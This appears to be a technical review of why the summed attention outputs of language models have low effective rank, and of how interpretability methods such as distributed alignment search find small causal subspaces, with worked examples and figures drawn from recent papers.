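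Differences in attention design don't account for the range either. GPT-2 and Pythia give each head its own keys and values, whereas Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. GPT-2 also encodes token positions differently from the newer models. Wang and colleagues point out that attention outputs have low rank under all of these designs, and the shares for models with grouped-query attention overlap with those for models without it.

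The largest of the seven models, Gemma-2-9B, has nine billion parameters. None of the seven is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a learned router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP blocks. The attention layers of such a model may look the same as those of an ordinary transformer, but their input, the residual stream, contains the outputs of a very different set of MLP blocks. A 60% share is a reasonable first guess for mixture-of-experts models and for larger models, but neither was measured here.

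### Queries, keys and values in larger models

Ramasinghe and colleagues studied a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, to learn how far keys and values could be compressed. When several machines train one model on very long texts, each machine processes part of the text and must send its keys and values to all the others, which is extremely slow over ordinary internet connections. They found very low stable ranks in every layer, about 0.1% of the maximum for queries and keys and 0.5% for values. They also report low stable ranks in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models.

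These results are stable ranks of vectors that the attention layer never adds to the residual stream, so they don't show whether the 60% figure holds for larger models. The formula that Ramasinghe and colleagues give also doesn't subtract the mean, so a large average shared by all tokens would by itself push the stable rank towards 1.

Queries and keys determine only the attention weights. Even if every key lay along a single direction, the weights could still vary from token to token, and the layer would average values that might span many dimensions. Values are more directly related to the output, since each head's output is a weighted average of them, but their rank doesn't determine the output's rank. If two heads have identical values but attend to different tokens, the second head's values add nothing to the rank of the concatenated values. The two heads' outputs can still vary independently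 because they average over different tokens, so the concatenated outputs may have up to twice the rank of the values. The output projection then changes the spectrum again.

The training experiments in the same paper are more informative than the stable ranks. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model while compressing its keys by 98% and its values by 95% in every layer but the last. Its perplexity on web text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 17.06, compared with 17.18 without compression. Models can thus learn to work with keys and values in a small part of the available space, but this doesn't show that models trained without compression keep them there.

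Shorter runs of 10,000 steps indicate where compression starts to hurt performance. The standard setting gave a perplexity of 22.64. Compressing the values by 98% as well raised it to 24.74, and compressing the keys by 99% while keeping value compression at 95% raised it to 24.68. So this model needed more than 1% of the dimensions for its keys and more than 2% for its values. Both thresholds are several times the stable-rank percentages measured in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but it fits the point that stable rank misses weaker directions that a model may use.

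Their method also rotates a common subspace slightly for each chunk of text, by an angle that the model predicts from the chunk's average activation. Without the rotation, perplexity rose from 22.64 to 26.57. Different passages may use different directions, but this may not explain the whole benefit, because random rotations gave 24.93, which is also better than a fixed subspace. Part of the benefit may come from not holding the model to a single subspace, whether or not the rotation suits the passage.

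Wang and colleagues distinguish their finding from three older lines of research on low rank in attention: approximating the matrix of attention weights by a low-rank one, compressing models by giving their weight matrices fewer dimensions, and studying how a single head's small dimension limits it. None of these concerns the summed output of all the heads.

### Attention and MLP layers at a bottleneck

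A different kind of measurement seems to conflict with the finding that attention outputs are low-rank. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measured the effective rank of the residual stream across the layers of 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families as they read multiple-choice questions. The rank typically falls to a minimum partway through the network and then rises. At this minimum, attention layers raise the rank of the stream and MLP layers lower it.

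Eliasof forms a matrix from the stream vectors of one prompt at one layer, subtracts their mean and computes the covariance between every pair of tokens. Eliasof then calculates the effective rank from the eigenvalues of that covariance, so it is the squared version, measured within a single text. Over nearly 20,000 combinations of prompt and model, the effective rank rose by an average of about 23 from its minimum to the last layer.

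A long first-token vector can cause such a minimum, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Eliasof therefore repeated the analysis with every token's centred vector scaled to the same length. The minimum still fell inside the network for 91% of prompts, down from almost 100% before scaling, so unusually long vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The bottleneck is also a product of training, since the profile across layers in Pythia-410M starts nearly flat and develops its dip as training proceeds.

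To separate the effects of attention and MLP layers, Eliasof recorded the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three sets of questions. At the bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average (95% interval 1.3% to 10.6%), and the MLP then lowered it by 6.6% (interval 1.7% to 12.9%). The intervals are wide, but attention raised the rank and the MLP lowered it in both models on all three sets of questions.

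This is compatible with attention outputs having a lower rank than MLP outputs, because the rank of a contribution doesn't determine how it changes the rank of the sum. In the earlier example, the stream of width 100 has an effective rank of 5.34 by the squared formula before the attention layer. The attention output, with a rank of 60, adds a little variance to many weak directions and raises the stream's effective rank to 5.52. Suppose an MLP layer now adds an output with a singular value of 25 along one of the five strong directions, reinforcing what is already there, and 1 along each of the other 99. By the formula that Wang and colleagues use, this output has an effective rank of about 65, higher than that of the attention output. But the stream's effective rank falls to 5.29, because the output makes one dominant direction even more dominant.

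The rank of the sum depends on how each contribution lines up with the directions that already dominate the stream. Eliasof did not measure the rank of the attention outputs, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the 60% figure. It does count against one simple explanation of small causal subspaces, that attention layers narrow the stream by writing to it in few directions, because the MLP layers are the ones that reduce the stream's rank at the bottleneck of these two models.

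## Why the summed output of many heads has low effective rank

The attention outputs of the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B have an effective rank of only about 2,500, although the matrix shapes allow the layer to write in all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. Some of the reduction may come from the way heads average their inputs, and some comes from the output projection. Part of the reduction would appear even with random weights.

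### Inputs and averaging

A head's result for a token is a weighted average of value vectors, and each value vector is a linear function of the layer's input. Inputs that span few directions therefore limit what the layer can write. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LimiX-2M*, a paper on transformers for tables of data, prove this for an extreme case. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who measured attention outputs.) Earlier models of this kind, such as TabPFN-v2, embed the number $x_t$ in a table cell as $x_t a + b$, with the same two vectors $a$ and $b$ for every cell. Without the labels that mark each column, the input matrix then has a rank of at most 2. Let $x$ be the column of cell values, $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, and $M_i = W_i^V W_i^O$ the product of head $i$'s value and output matrices. The attention weights for each token sum to one, so averaging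 leaves the constant $b$ unchanged, and

$$O = \sum_{i=1}^{H} (A_i x)(a M_i) + \mathbf{1}\sum_{i=1}^{H} b M_i.$$

Each term in the first sum and the final term have rank at most 1, so $H$ heads can produce an output of rank at most $H+1$, however wide the model is. Reaching this bound requires the heads to attend differently. If all the $A_i$ were equal, the output would have rank at most 2, like the input. To avoid this limit, they replace the linear embedding with a nonlinear one in their own model.

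This limit doesn't constrain the output in most of the language models measured so far, because their residual streams have a high effective rank. But averaging can lower the effective rank even when the inputs fill the space. Suppose that value vectors vary equally in 100 directions. All tokens in a document have the same components along ten of these directions, which might reflect the document's language or topic, and vary independently along the other ninety. A head that averages evenly over 100 tokens preserves the ten shared components and cuts the standard deviation along the other ninety to a tenth. Pooled over many documents, the outputs have the same relative singular values as the earlier example, ten of 10 and ninety of 1, so the effective rank drops from 100 to 57.

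A head that puts all its weight on one token would lose nothing this way. The size of the effect depends on how widely heads spread their attention and how much the tokens of a document have in common. If the values were independent along every direction, averaging would shrink all directions equally and leave the effective rank unchanged.

Grouped-query attention makes heads more dependent on one another by having them share keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set, so a token has 1,024 value coordinates instead of 4,096. Each head still has its own queries, so it can weight the shared values differently. If the four heads in every group always used the same attention weights, their outputs would be identical, and the rank of the attention output could not exceed 1,024. The measured effective rank is more than twice that, and effective rank never exceeds ordinary rank,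 so heads that share values must attend differently.

Sharing values may still make the heads' outputs more alike, but it isn't necessary for the low rank, because Wang and colleagues found similar percentages in GPT-2 and Pythia, where every head has its own values.

### Splitting the variance between the heads and the output projection

The next step is the multiplication by $W_O$. To separate its effect from that of the concatenated head outputs $Z$, take any unit vector $e$ in the residual stream. The component of the attention output along $e$ is $Oe = ZW_Oe$. Write $v = W_Oe$ for the combination of head outputs that feeds this direction, and $\hat v = v/\lVert v\rVert$ for the same combination scaled to unit length. Then $Oe = \lVert v\rVert\, Z\hat v$, and

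$$\mathrm{Var}(Oe) = \mathrm{Var}(Z\hat v)\cdot\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The variance of $Z\hat v$ measures how much the head outputs vary along that combination, and $\lVert v\rVert^2$ measures how strongly the output projection amplifies that variation. When $e$ is a principal direction of $O$, the square root of the left-hand side is proportional to the corresponding singular value, so the formula splits each singular value into a contribution from $Z$ and one from $W_O$.

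Whether an uneven output projection $W_O$ lowers the effective rank depends on how its weak directions line up with those of $Z$. Suppose $Z$ has two coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 1, which gives an effective rank of 1.89. A projection that halves the second coordinate changes the standard deviations to 2 and 0.5 and lowers the effective rank to 1.65. An equally uneven projection that halves the first coordinate instead makes both standard deviations 1 and raises the effective rank to 2.

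Wang and colleagues applied this split to the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The spectrum of $O$ closely follows the contribution of $Z$ along the strongest directions, while its decline in the tail comes mainly from $W_O$. They conclude that the output projection further compresses the head outputs, and cite the effective rank of $Z$ in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B as additional support.

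This is good evidence about where the low variance along the weak directions comes from, but weaker evidence about why $W_O$ is uneven. The analysis selects directions along which $O$ varies little, and these necessarily include directions that $W_O$ nearly cancels. A random matrix also nearly cancels some directions, so one needs to know how low the effective rank would be with a random output projection.

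### What random weights would give

The percentages for random weights below are calculations from random-matrix theory, not measurements that any of these papers report. Suppose that $Z$ varies equally and independently in all $d$ coordinates, and that the entries of $W_O$ are independent draws from a normal distribution. For large $d$, the singular values $s$ of a square matrix of this kind, suitably scaled, have the density

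$$f(s) = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{4-s^2}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 2.$$

Putting this into the definition of effective rank gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{erank}(O)}{d} \approx m\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\ln s]}{m}\right), \qquad m = \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{8}{3\pi}.$$

With $m \approx 0.849$ and $\mathbb{E}[s \ln s] \approx 0.045$, the result is about 0.80. An attention layer would thus have an effective rank of around 80% of the width even if the inputs from its heads were perfectly even and training had not changed its output projection. A measured effective rank of 60% should therefore be compared with 80% rather than 100%.

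The last matrix in an MLP layer has a different shape, mapping $4d$ hidden coordinates to $d$ outputs in GPT-2 and Pythia. A random matrix with these proportions has no singular values near zero, because each output direction sums over so many inputs. The singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times their typical size. If the hidden coordinates vary evenly, the effective rank is about 97% of the width.

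Part of the contrast between attention and MLP outputs may therefore come from matrix shape. The random baselines have a ratio of 0.83, while the measured ratios are 0.66 to 0.76, so shape could account for roughly half to 70% of the gap. This estimate is generous because the 97% figure assumes that the MLP's nonlinearity spreads the activations evenly over all $4d$ hidden dimensions. Without a nonlinearity, the activations would occupy only $d$ of those dimensions, and the projection would act much like a square one.

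The value matrices lower the baseline further if the heads have similar attention patterns. Consider the case where each head has its own values, all weights are random, and the inputs are isotropic (they vary equally in every direction). If the heads attend to unrelated tokens, their results are nearly uncorrelated and the effective rank stays at 80% of the width. If all the heads attend identically, the attention output is the input multiplied by two random square matrices in turn, and the effective rank falls to about 67%. The measured effective rank is also 67% of the width in GPT-2, and slightly to moderately lower in the Pythia models.

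Effective rank alone can't show that these layers are close to random, because two spectra with the same effective rank can have very different shapes, and real inputs aren't isotropic. In the 80% baseline, about 99% of the singular values exceed 1% of the largest and about 94% exceed 5%, compared with roughly 75% and 29% for Llama-3.1-8B. A few unusually strong directions would lower both of Llama's figures by raising the largest singular value, but the difference is too wide for an evenly driven random $W_O$ to fully describe the trained layer.

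### Overlap between heads

The February 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues emphasises the output projection, although it also mentions overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation. In the ICML abstract, Wang and colleagues instead attribute the low rank to overlap between the subspaces that different heads write to. These are largely two descriptions of one fact, as a case with two heads of dimension 2 in a model of width 4 shows. Let one head write along the first and second coordinates and the other along the second and third. The output projection stacks their strips:

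$$W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two heads have two dimensions each but share one, so together they span three. The singular values of $W_O$ are $\sqrt2$, 1, 1 and 0. In the variance split, $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is 2 along the shared coordinate, where both heads contribute, and 0 along the fourth, where neither does. In general, the rank of $W_O$ equals the dimension of the combined span of the heads' strips, so the rank falls short of its maximum by the number of dimensions lost to overlap between heads.

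The two descriptions differ in other cases. Suppose the heads write along perpendicular directions but one head's weights are a tenth the size of the other's. The heads don't overlap, but the singular values are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and with even inputs the effective rank is only 2.7. The low effective rank here comes from $W_O$ but not from overlap. Heads can also write along perpendicular directions with equal strength but always produce the same numbers, because they attend to the same tokens and extract the same information. The output then has half the rank that the weights allow, because of $Z$. "Overlap" covers this last case only if it refers to the heads' actual outputs and not just to the directions in their weights.

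The preprint calls overlap inevitable, and supports this with the inequality

$$\dim\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{span}(O_i)\Big) \le \sum_i \dim\big(\mathrm{span}(O_i)\big) = H\,d_{\text{head}} = d,$$

where $O_i$ is the contribution of head $i$. (The preprint writes a union on the left; the space that the heads span together is their sum.) This is only an upper limit, which perpendicular subspaces would reach, so counting dimensions doesn't force any overlap. Random subspaces with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's heads would almost certainly not share a single exact direction either. They would meet at oblique angles, and those angles account for nearly all of the drop from 100% to 80% in the random baseline, since the singular values within each random strip are almost equal. Whether trained heads overlap more than random ones is a question for measurement.

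### How much trained heads overlap

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use a measure that handles partial overlap. It rests on the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each further angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For two $m$-dimensional subspaces with projection matrices $P$ and $P'$, the projection kernel is

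$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos^2\theta_i = \mathrm{tr}(PP').$$

The score runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to $m$ for identical ones. The two heads above score 1, the number of dimensions they share. Yamagiwa and colleagues judge scores against a reference distribution for random subspaces, because even random subspaces score above zero. In GPT-2 small, with 64 dimensions per head and a width of 768, the random average is $64^2/768$, or about 5.3. The same score could measure the overlap between head outputs within a layer, but they compare what heads in an earlier layer write with what heads in a later layer read.

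A single number links this measure to the rank of the output. Let $R$ be the average of $\mathrm{PK}/d_{\text{head}}$ over all pairs of heads in a layer. If each head's strip of $W_O$ has perpendicular rows of unit length and $Z$ varies equally and independently in every coordinate, then the participation ratio satisfies

$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}(O)}{d} = \frac{1}{1+(H-1)R}.$$

In the example with two heads, $R = 1/2$ and the participation ratio is 2.67 out of 4. For random subspaces, $R$ averages $1/H$, which gives a participation ratio of just over half the width. Under the formula, even weak overlap matters when there are many heads, because each head in a layer of 32 can overlap with 31 others.

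*Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) measured this average within layers and found it well above chance. In GPT-2 small it was 0.188, against 0.083 for random subspaces, and it rose from 0.149 in the first layer to 0.234 in the last. In Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.100, against 0.031. Every layer of both models exceeded the random baseline, while an untrained GPT-2 matched it, so the excess comes from training.

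But Xiao and colleagues used the query matrices, which determine which positions a head attends to, not the subspace it writes to. If the output subspaces of GPT-2 small overlapped by the same amount, the formula would give a participation ratio of 33% of the width instead of 52%, but the query measurements don't show that they do. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of average also can't distinguish a few nearly identical heads from many that overlap slightly.

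In a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that heads in the same layer read from and write to, giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. Among heads involved in attending to the previous token, the read subspaces were about as similar as random ones or slightly less similar, and the write subspaces were about as similar as random ones or slightly more similar. The researchers call these effects very weak. Among heads that attend to the last punctuation mark or line break, the write subspaces were also somewhat more similar than random ones.

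This is the closest measurement to the quantity on which the overlap explanation depends, and it supports that explanation only slightly. The model is small, though, and the weighting used only text on which a particular part of the attention layer mattered. Neither study measured the overlap of write subspaces in the models where Wang and colleagues found an effective rank near 60%, so the evidence for overlap beyond the random level in those models is still indirect.

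### Rank collapse within a text

An older theory also predicts that attention loses rank, but it concerns a different matrix. In 2021, Dong and colleagues studied networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or MLPs. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) restates their result that the vectors of all tokens in a text converge to a single direction, doubly exponentially in depth. Each layer replaces vectors with averages of the previous layer's vectors, which pulls them together. Doubly exponential convergence means that a remaining difference might shrink from 0.1 to 0.001 to 0.000000001 over successive layers, with the number of decimal places tripling each time.

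Real transformers add the attention output to the old vectors through residual connections. Cirrincione proves that if the vectors of a text lack full rank, this addition raises the rank for almost every such input, even without an MLP, though exact cancellation is possible. He also proves that layer normalisation, the rescaling that many models apply before each layer, leaves the rank of the centred token vectors unchanged under mild conditions. On this account, the MLP isn't needed to prevent collapse, but it produces directions outside the span of the original token embeddings, which attention layers alone can't do.

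These theorems concern ordinary rank, which counts every nonzero singular value equally, even one as small as one billionth. They rule out exact collapse for almost all inputs, but the vectors can still become nearly identical, which would give them a low effective rank.

*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2025) describes a kind of collapse that occurs within a single layer as the text gets longer. In randomly initialized networks, the attention matrix develops a gap between its largest singular value and the rest. The component with the largest singular value roughly averages over the whole text, so every token receives nearly the same output. Removing that component reduces the collapse.

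Trained attention weights are less uniform than random ones. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, analyse an idealised score matrix with its singular values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a text of $\ell$ tokens without a mask, a token with diagonal score $s$ gives itself the weight

$$\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+\ell-1}.$$

With $\ell = 1{,}000$ tokens, a score of 10 gives a weight of 96%, while a score of 3 gives 2% and leaves the token with roughly the overall average. The weight changes from small to large near $\ln \ell$, which is about 6.9 here. If $k$ scores are far above $\ln \ell$ and the rest are far below it, then for long texts the attention matrix keeps about $k+1$ directions, one for each of the $k$ strong scores and one for the shared average.

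The mask in models that predict the next token weakens this effect. When all scores are zero, attention without a mask gives every token the same average, and the attention matrix has rank 1. With the mask, each token averages only over itself and the tokens before it, so the averages differ. Li and Yao show that in their model, with a fixed number of strong scores and bounded weak ones, the stable rank of the masked attention matrix grows with the logarithm of the text's length, but stays bounded without the mask. Their diagonal model keeps the strengths of the scores but discards their arrangement among the tokens, so it isolates one effect of the softmax and doesn't predict the rank of a trained layer.

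These results all describe how similar the tokens of one text become, whereas the effective rank near 60% describes vectors pooled from many texts. Collapse within texts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low pooled rank. Pooled vectors can fill the whole space even if each text has collapsed to a single vector, and a layer could give every token in a text a distinct vector while writing only within a fixed set of 2,500 dimensions.

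The two are still connected through averaging. An attention matrix mixes tokens with the same weights for all 128 coordinates of a head's values, so it favours some directions only if the tokens of a text agree more along them than along others, as in the example where the effective rank dropped to 57. Theories of rank collapse explain why heads might average broadly, but not why tokens agree more along some directions. In Eliasof's within-text measurements, attention raised the effective rank of the stream at the bottleneck, which is also evidence against treating attention layers as a general source of collapse.

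### Weight decay

Training itself may favour low rank. Weight decay, a standard part of training, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, much like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. An attention head multiplies its value matrix by its strip of the output projection, and squared penalties on two factors act differently from a squared penalty on their product. If a singular value $\sigma$ of the product comes from factors $a$ and $b$ with $ab = \sigma$, the cheapest choice is $a = b = \sqrt\sigma$, at a cost of $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2) = \sigma$. Over whole matrices this gives

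$$\min_{AB=M}\ \tfrac12\left(\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2\right) = \sum_i \sigma_i(M),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Products with singular values of (1, 1) and ($\sqrt2$, 0) have the same sum of squares, but the penalty is 2 for one and only 1.41 for the other. The penalty therefore favours putting the same total strength into fewer directions.

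Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, found that weight decay significantly reduced the rank of both the key-query product and the value-output product in trained networks, even when the network never saw the same training example twice. They also found that low rank in these products can damage a language model's performance, and they found advantages in setting weight decay for attention layers separately from the other weights.

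This mechanism works inside each head and doesn't require heads to overlap. If every head in Llama-3.1-8B used only 80 of its 128 dimensions, the layer could write in at most 2,560 dimensions, or 62.5% of the width, even if the heads wrote to perpendicular subspaces. The figure of 80 is hypothetical, but the example shows that we can't tell from a measured rank near 60% of the width alone whether the heads are narrow or overlapping.

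*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) confirms, in a more modern training set-up, that the rank of both products falls steadily as weight decay increases. At the default value of 0.1, however, the matrices are close to full rank, and it took a value of 1.0 to halve the rank of the key-query product. Weight decay is therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in models trained with ordinary settings.

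Xiao and colleagues suggest that weight decay also makes heads alike. If two heads' query matrices must add up to a fixed total, the sum of their squared entries is smallest when the matrices are identical. They present this as a toy model, and its constraint is artificial because an attention layer never adds the query matrices of different heads. The layer adds the heads' outputs, and heads that attend to different tokens can't split a computation this way.

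Another of their results may better explain the weak tail of $W_O$. They prove that, in a linear classifier with fixed inputs, any part of the weights that reads from directions absent from the data shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $t$ the training time. The loss gradient on that part is zero, so only weight decay changes it. The same reasoning applies to the output side of an attention layer. If moving the residual stream along $e$ doesn't affect the loss, then the loss gradient on $W_Oe$ is zero and weight decay shrinks $W_Oe$. Attention would then write weakly in directions that later layers don't use. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but one could test the idea by checking whether the directions with the smallest $\lVert W_Oe\rVert$ are also the ones along which small changes leave the model's output scores unchanged.

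## How causal subspaces are found, and how large they are

The small causal subspaces for real and painted colours described earlier were found with distributed alignment search (DAS). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

### A swap between two runs

Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a tiny network that computes logical "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two hidden units:

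$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ holds the first input. To test this, she runs the network on a base input (false, true) and a source input (true, true), then copies $h_1$ from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention. If she were right, the network would now compute "true and true" and output "true". But $h_1$ is 0.60 in the source run and $h_2$ is 0.94 in the base run. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

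The hypothesis fails only because it uses the wrong coordinates. Rotating the hidden vector by −20° gives new coordinates $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. Copying $y_1$ from the source and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is "true". The first input therefore occupies one dimension, tilted at 20° to the hidden units' axes.

### Learning the rotation

In a language model nobody knows the angle in advance, so DAS learns it. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations at the same layer and token position in the base and source runs, and let $R$ be a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ perpendicular columns of unit length. The swap is

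$$h' = h_b + RR^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

This replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the $k$-dimensional subspace and leaves the other $d-k$ dimensions unchanged. The model then finishes its computation from $h'$.

The researcher also needs a hypothesis about the algorithm, because the algorithm determines the right answer $y^*$ after each swap. Training minimises the average of

$$-\ln p(y^* \mid h')$$

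over many pairs of inputs. Gradient descent changes only $R$, and the model's own weights stay fixed. In the colour experiments, Steele and colleagues needed only about 150 training steps.

What $R$ learns depends on the pairs. With the base (false, true) and the source (true, false), swapping in the source's first input should give "true", although neither run gives "true" by itself. Copying the whole activation would give "false". Such pairs force the search to find a subspace that carries one variable and leaves the others in place. Without them, a subspace that copies far too much can get a perfect score.

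The final score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of held-out pairs for which the model's output after a swap matches the algorithm's. It should be compared with a control, since some swaps leave the right answer unchanged and others may produce it by chance.

A perfect score doesn't show what a subspace contains. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace that passed every test for representing the relation between the two words (for example, that "dog" entails "animal"). Closer inspection showed that it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. In a different network, trained to compare pairs of objects, the subspaces representing whether two objects are equal could not be broken down into the objects' identities.

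### From a sweep to a dimension

The basic method requires choosing $k$ before training. The simplest solution, described in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), is to train a separate rotation for each candidate $k$ and keep the best. The mediator dimension is then the smallest $k$ whose held-out accuracy reaches a chosen level.

Steele and colleagues tried subspaces of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B. In the run described earlier, one dimension switched 88% of answers, two switched 97% and four switched 100%. The mediator dimension in that run is therefore 2 if the threshold is 95%, and 3 or 4 if it is 100%. Over three random seeds, with 200 held-out items each, one dimension switched 96% of answers on average, with a range of 88% to 100%.

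A random direction scored 56% on average in the same test, which is surprisingly high. Swapping a random $k$-dimensional subspace moves the activation, along any given direction, an average of $k/d$ of the way from base to source. For one dimension out of 2,048, that is about 0.05%, far too little to transfer a variable. Steele and colleagues attribute the 56% to leakage of the painted colour through the swap. Some of it may also come from items where the model would have given that colour anyway. Either way, the evidence for the learned direction is its 40-point margin over the random control.

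### Boundless DAS

For activations of width 1,024, a complete sweep over $k$ would take 1,024 separate searches at each layer and token. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) avoids this sweep with Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation.

It trains a full $d \times d$ rotation $Q$ and a boundary $b$. For a single variable that occupies the first coordinates after rotation, the essential part of the method is a mask with one weight for each coordinate $i$:

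$$m_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-i)/\beta}}.$$

The swap takes a fraction $m_i$ of coordinate $i$ from the source and the rest from the base:

$$h' = Q^\top\big[(1-m)\circ Qh_b + m\circ Qh_s\big],$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. If $b$ is 100 and the temperature $\beta$ is 50, coordinate 50 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 150 a weight of 0.27. Because the weights change smoothly with $b$, gradient descent can move the boundary. Training gradually lowers the temperature until the mask is practically a step, with weights of 1 below the boundary and 0 above it, and the researchers then round it off.

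Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model of width 4,096. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount lay between two prices. They tested the hypothesis that the model makes two yes-or-no comparisons, one with each price. In the best positions, interchange accuracy was at least 85%, Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, while random rotations gave about 50%. Under a rival hypothesis, that the model measures the amount's distance from the midpoint of the two prices, interchange accuracy reached only about 72%, and random rotations gave 60%.

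The training objective stated by Wu and colleagues has no penalty on subspace size. If every subspace from 4 to 400 dimensions gave the same answers, the loss would not favour the smallest. Training reduces the learned size $k$ only through pairs on which copying too many dimensions raises the loss. The learned $k$ is therefore an upper limit on the mediator dimension if accuracy is high, but accuracy was not high for the carry digit.

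### Difference of means

A cheaper approach skips the training and uses the difference between two average activations:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{painting}} - \bar h_{\text{reality}}.$$

The researcher can add a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream or, as in DAS, swap the component along $v$ between runs. The subspace is always one-dimensional, so the method can show that one dimension is enough but can't determine how many a variable needs. It has had some successes, such as finding directions that control whether chat models refuse a request.

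The difference of means failed for Steele and colleagues. Swapping along it switched 59% of answers, hardly more than the 56% for a random direction. DAS did find a working direction at the same layer.

Suppose, for example, that the averages for two conditions differ by 3 along a direction that later layers ignore and by 1 along a direction that they use. The vector $v$ is then (3, 1). If every activation equalled its condition's average, a swap along $v$ would work perfectly. But activations vary, and a particular pair might differ by −2 along the ignored direction and still by 1 along the used one. The swap then moves the coordinate that later layers use by −0.5 instead of 1. DAS would learn to avoid the ignored direction because such errors increase its loss.

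### The sizes that studies report

Reported sizes run from one dimension to more than a thousand.

| Variable | Model and site | Coordinates searched | $k$ | Share | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour to report, real or painted (Steele and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-3B, one token, layer 34 of 36 | 2,048 | 1 | 0.05% | 96% of answers switch | Random direction: 56% |
| The same | Pythia-2.8b, one token, layer 19 of 32 | 2,560 | 1 | 0.04% | 100% of answers switch | One-dimensional baseline: 58% |
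| Sum of three numbers (Pîslar and colleagues) | GPT-2 small, all tokens together, every layer | 4,608 | 256 | 5.6% | 100% interchange accuracy | Same search fails for single numbers at layer 11 |
| Word that fits a description (Xu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-70B, last token, about layer 42 | 8,192 | 1,180 | 14% | 98% of lost log-probability restored | Random subspaces of equal size restore far less |

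The summation result comes from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then ran DAS on the residual streams of all the tokens at once. Six tokens of width 768 give 4,608 coordinates, so 256 dimensions are 5.6% of the space. The paper also gives the size as 5 × 768, or 3,840, which would raise the share to 6.7%. Comparing 256 dimensions with the 768 of a single token would overstate the share by a factor of five or six.

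Pîslar and colleagues got similar results with sizes of 64 and 128 and tried nothing smaller, so their result is an upper limit on the size, and probably a loose one.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 48 worked examples such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", followed by a new description, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They then used generalised canonical correlation analysis to find directions along which the middle and late layers represent the concepts in the same way. They shuffled the concepts separately in each layer 500 times and kept the directions whose agreement across layers exceeded 95% of the shuffled results, which left 1,180 directions in Llama-3.1-70B.

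They intervened only after this step, first replacing the query with a wrong one, which lowered the probability of the correct word. They then copied in the 1,180-dimensional component from an intact run, which restored 98% of the lost log-probability at about layer 42. When they corrupted the worked examples instead, restoring the component recovered 91% of the loss if the descriptions were wrong and 88% if the words were wrong.

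The number 1,180 therefore counts the directions on which layers agree, and a search trained on the swap itself might need fewer. Xu and colleagues also tried six other sizes between 64 and 2,048, and chose 1,180 because larger subspaces were less consistent between layers and between sets of examples. Swaps of 64 dimensions already restored more than random ones, and the effect kept growing beyond 1,180. The causal results show no threshold at 1,180 that would identify it as the dimension of a mediator.

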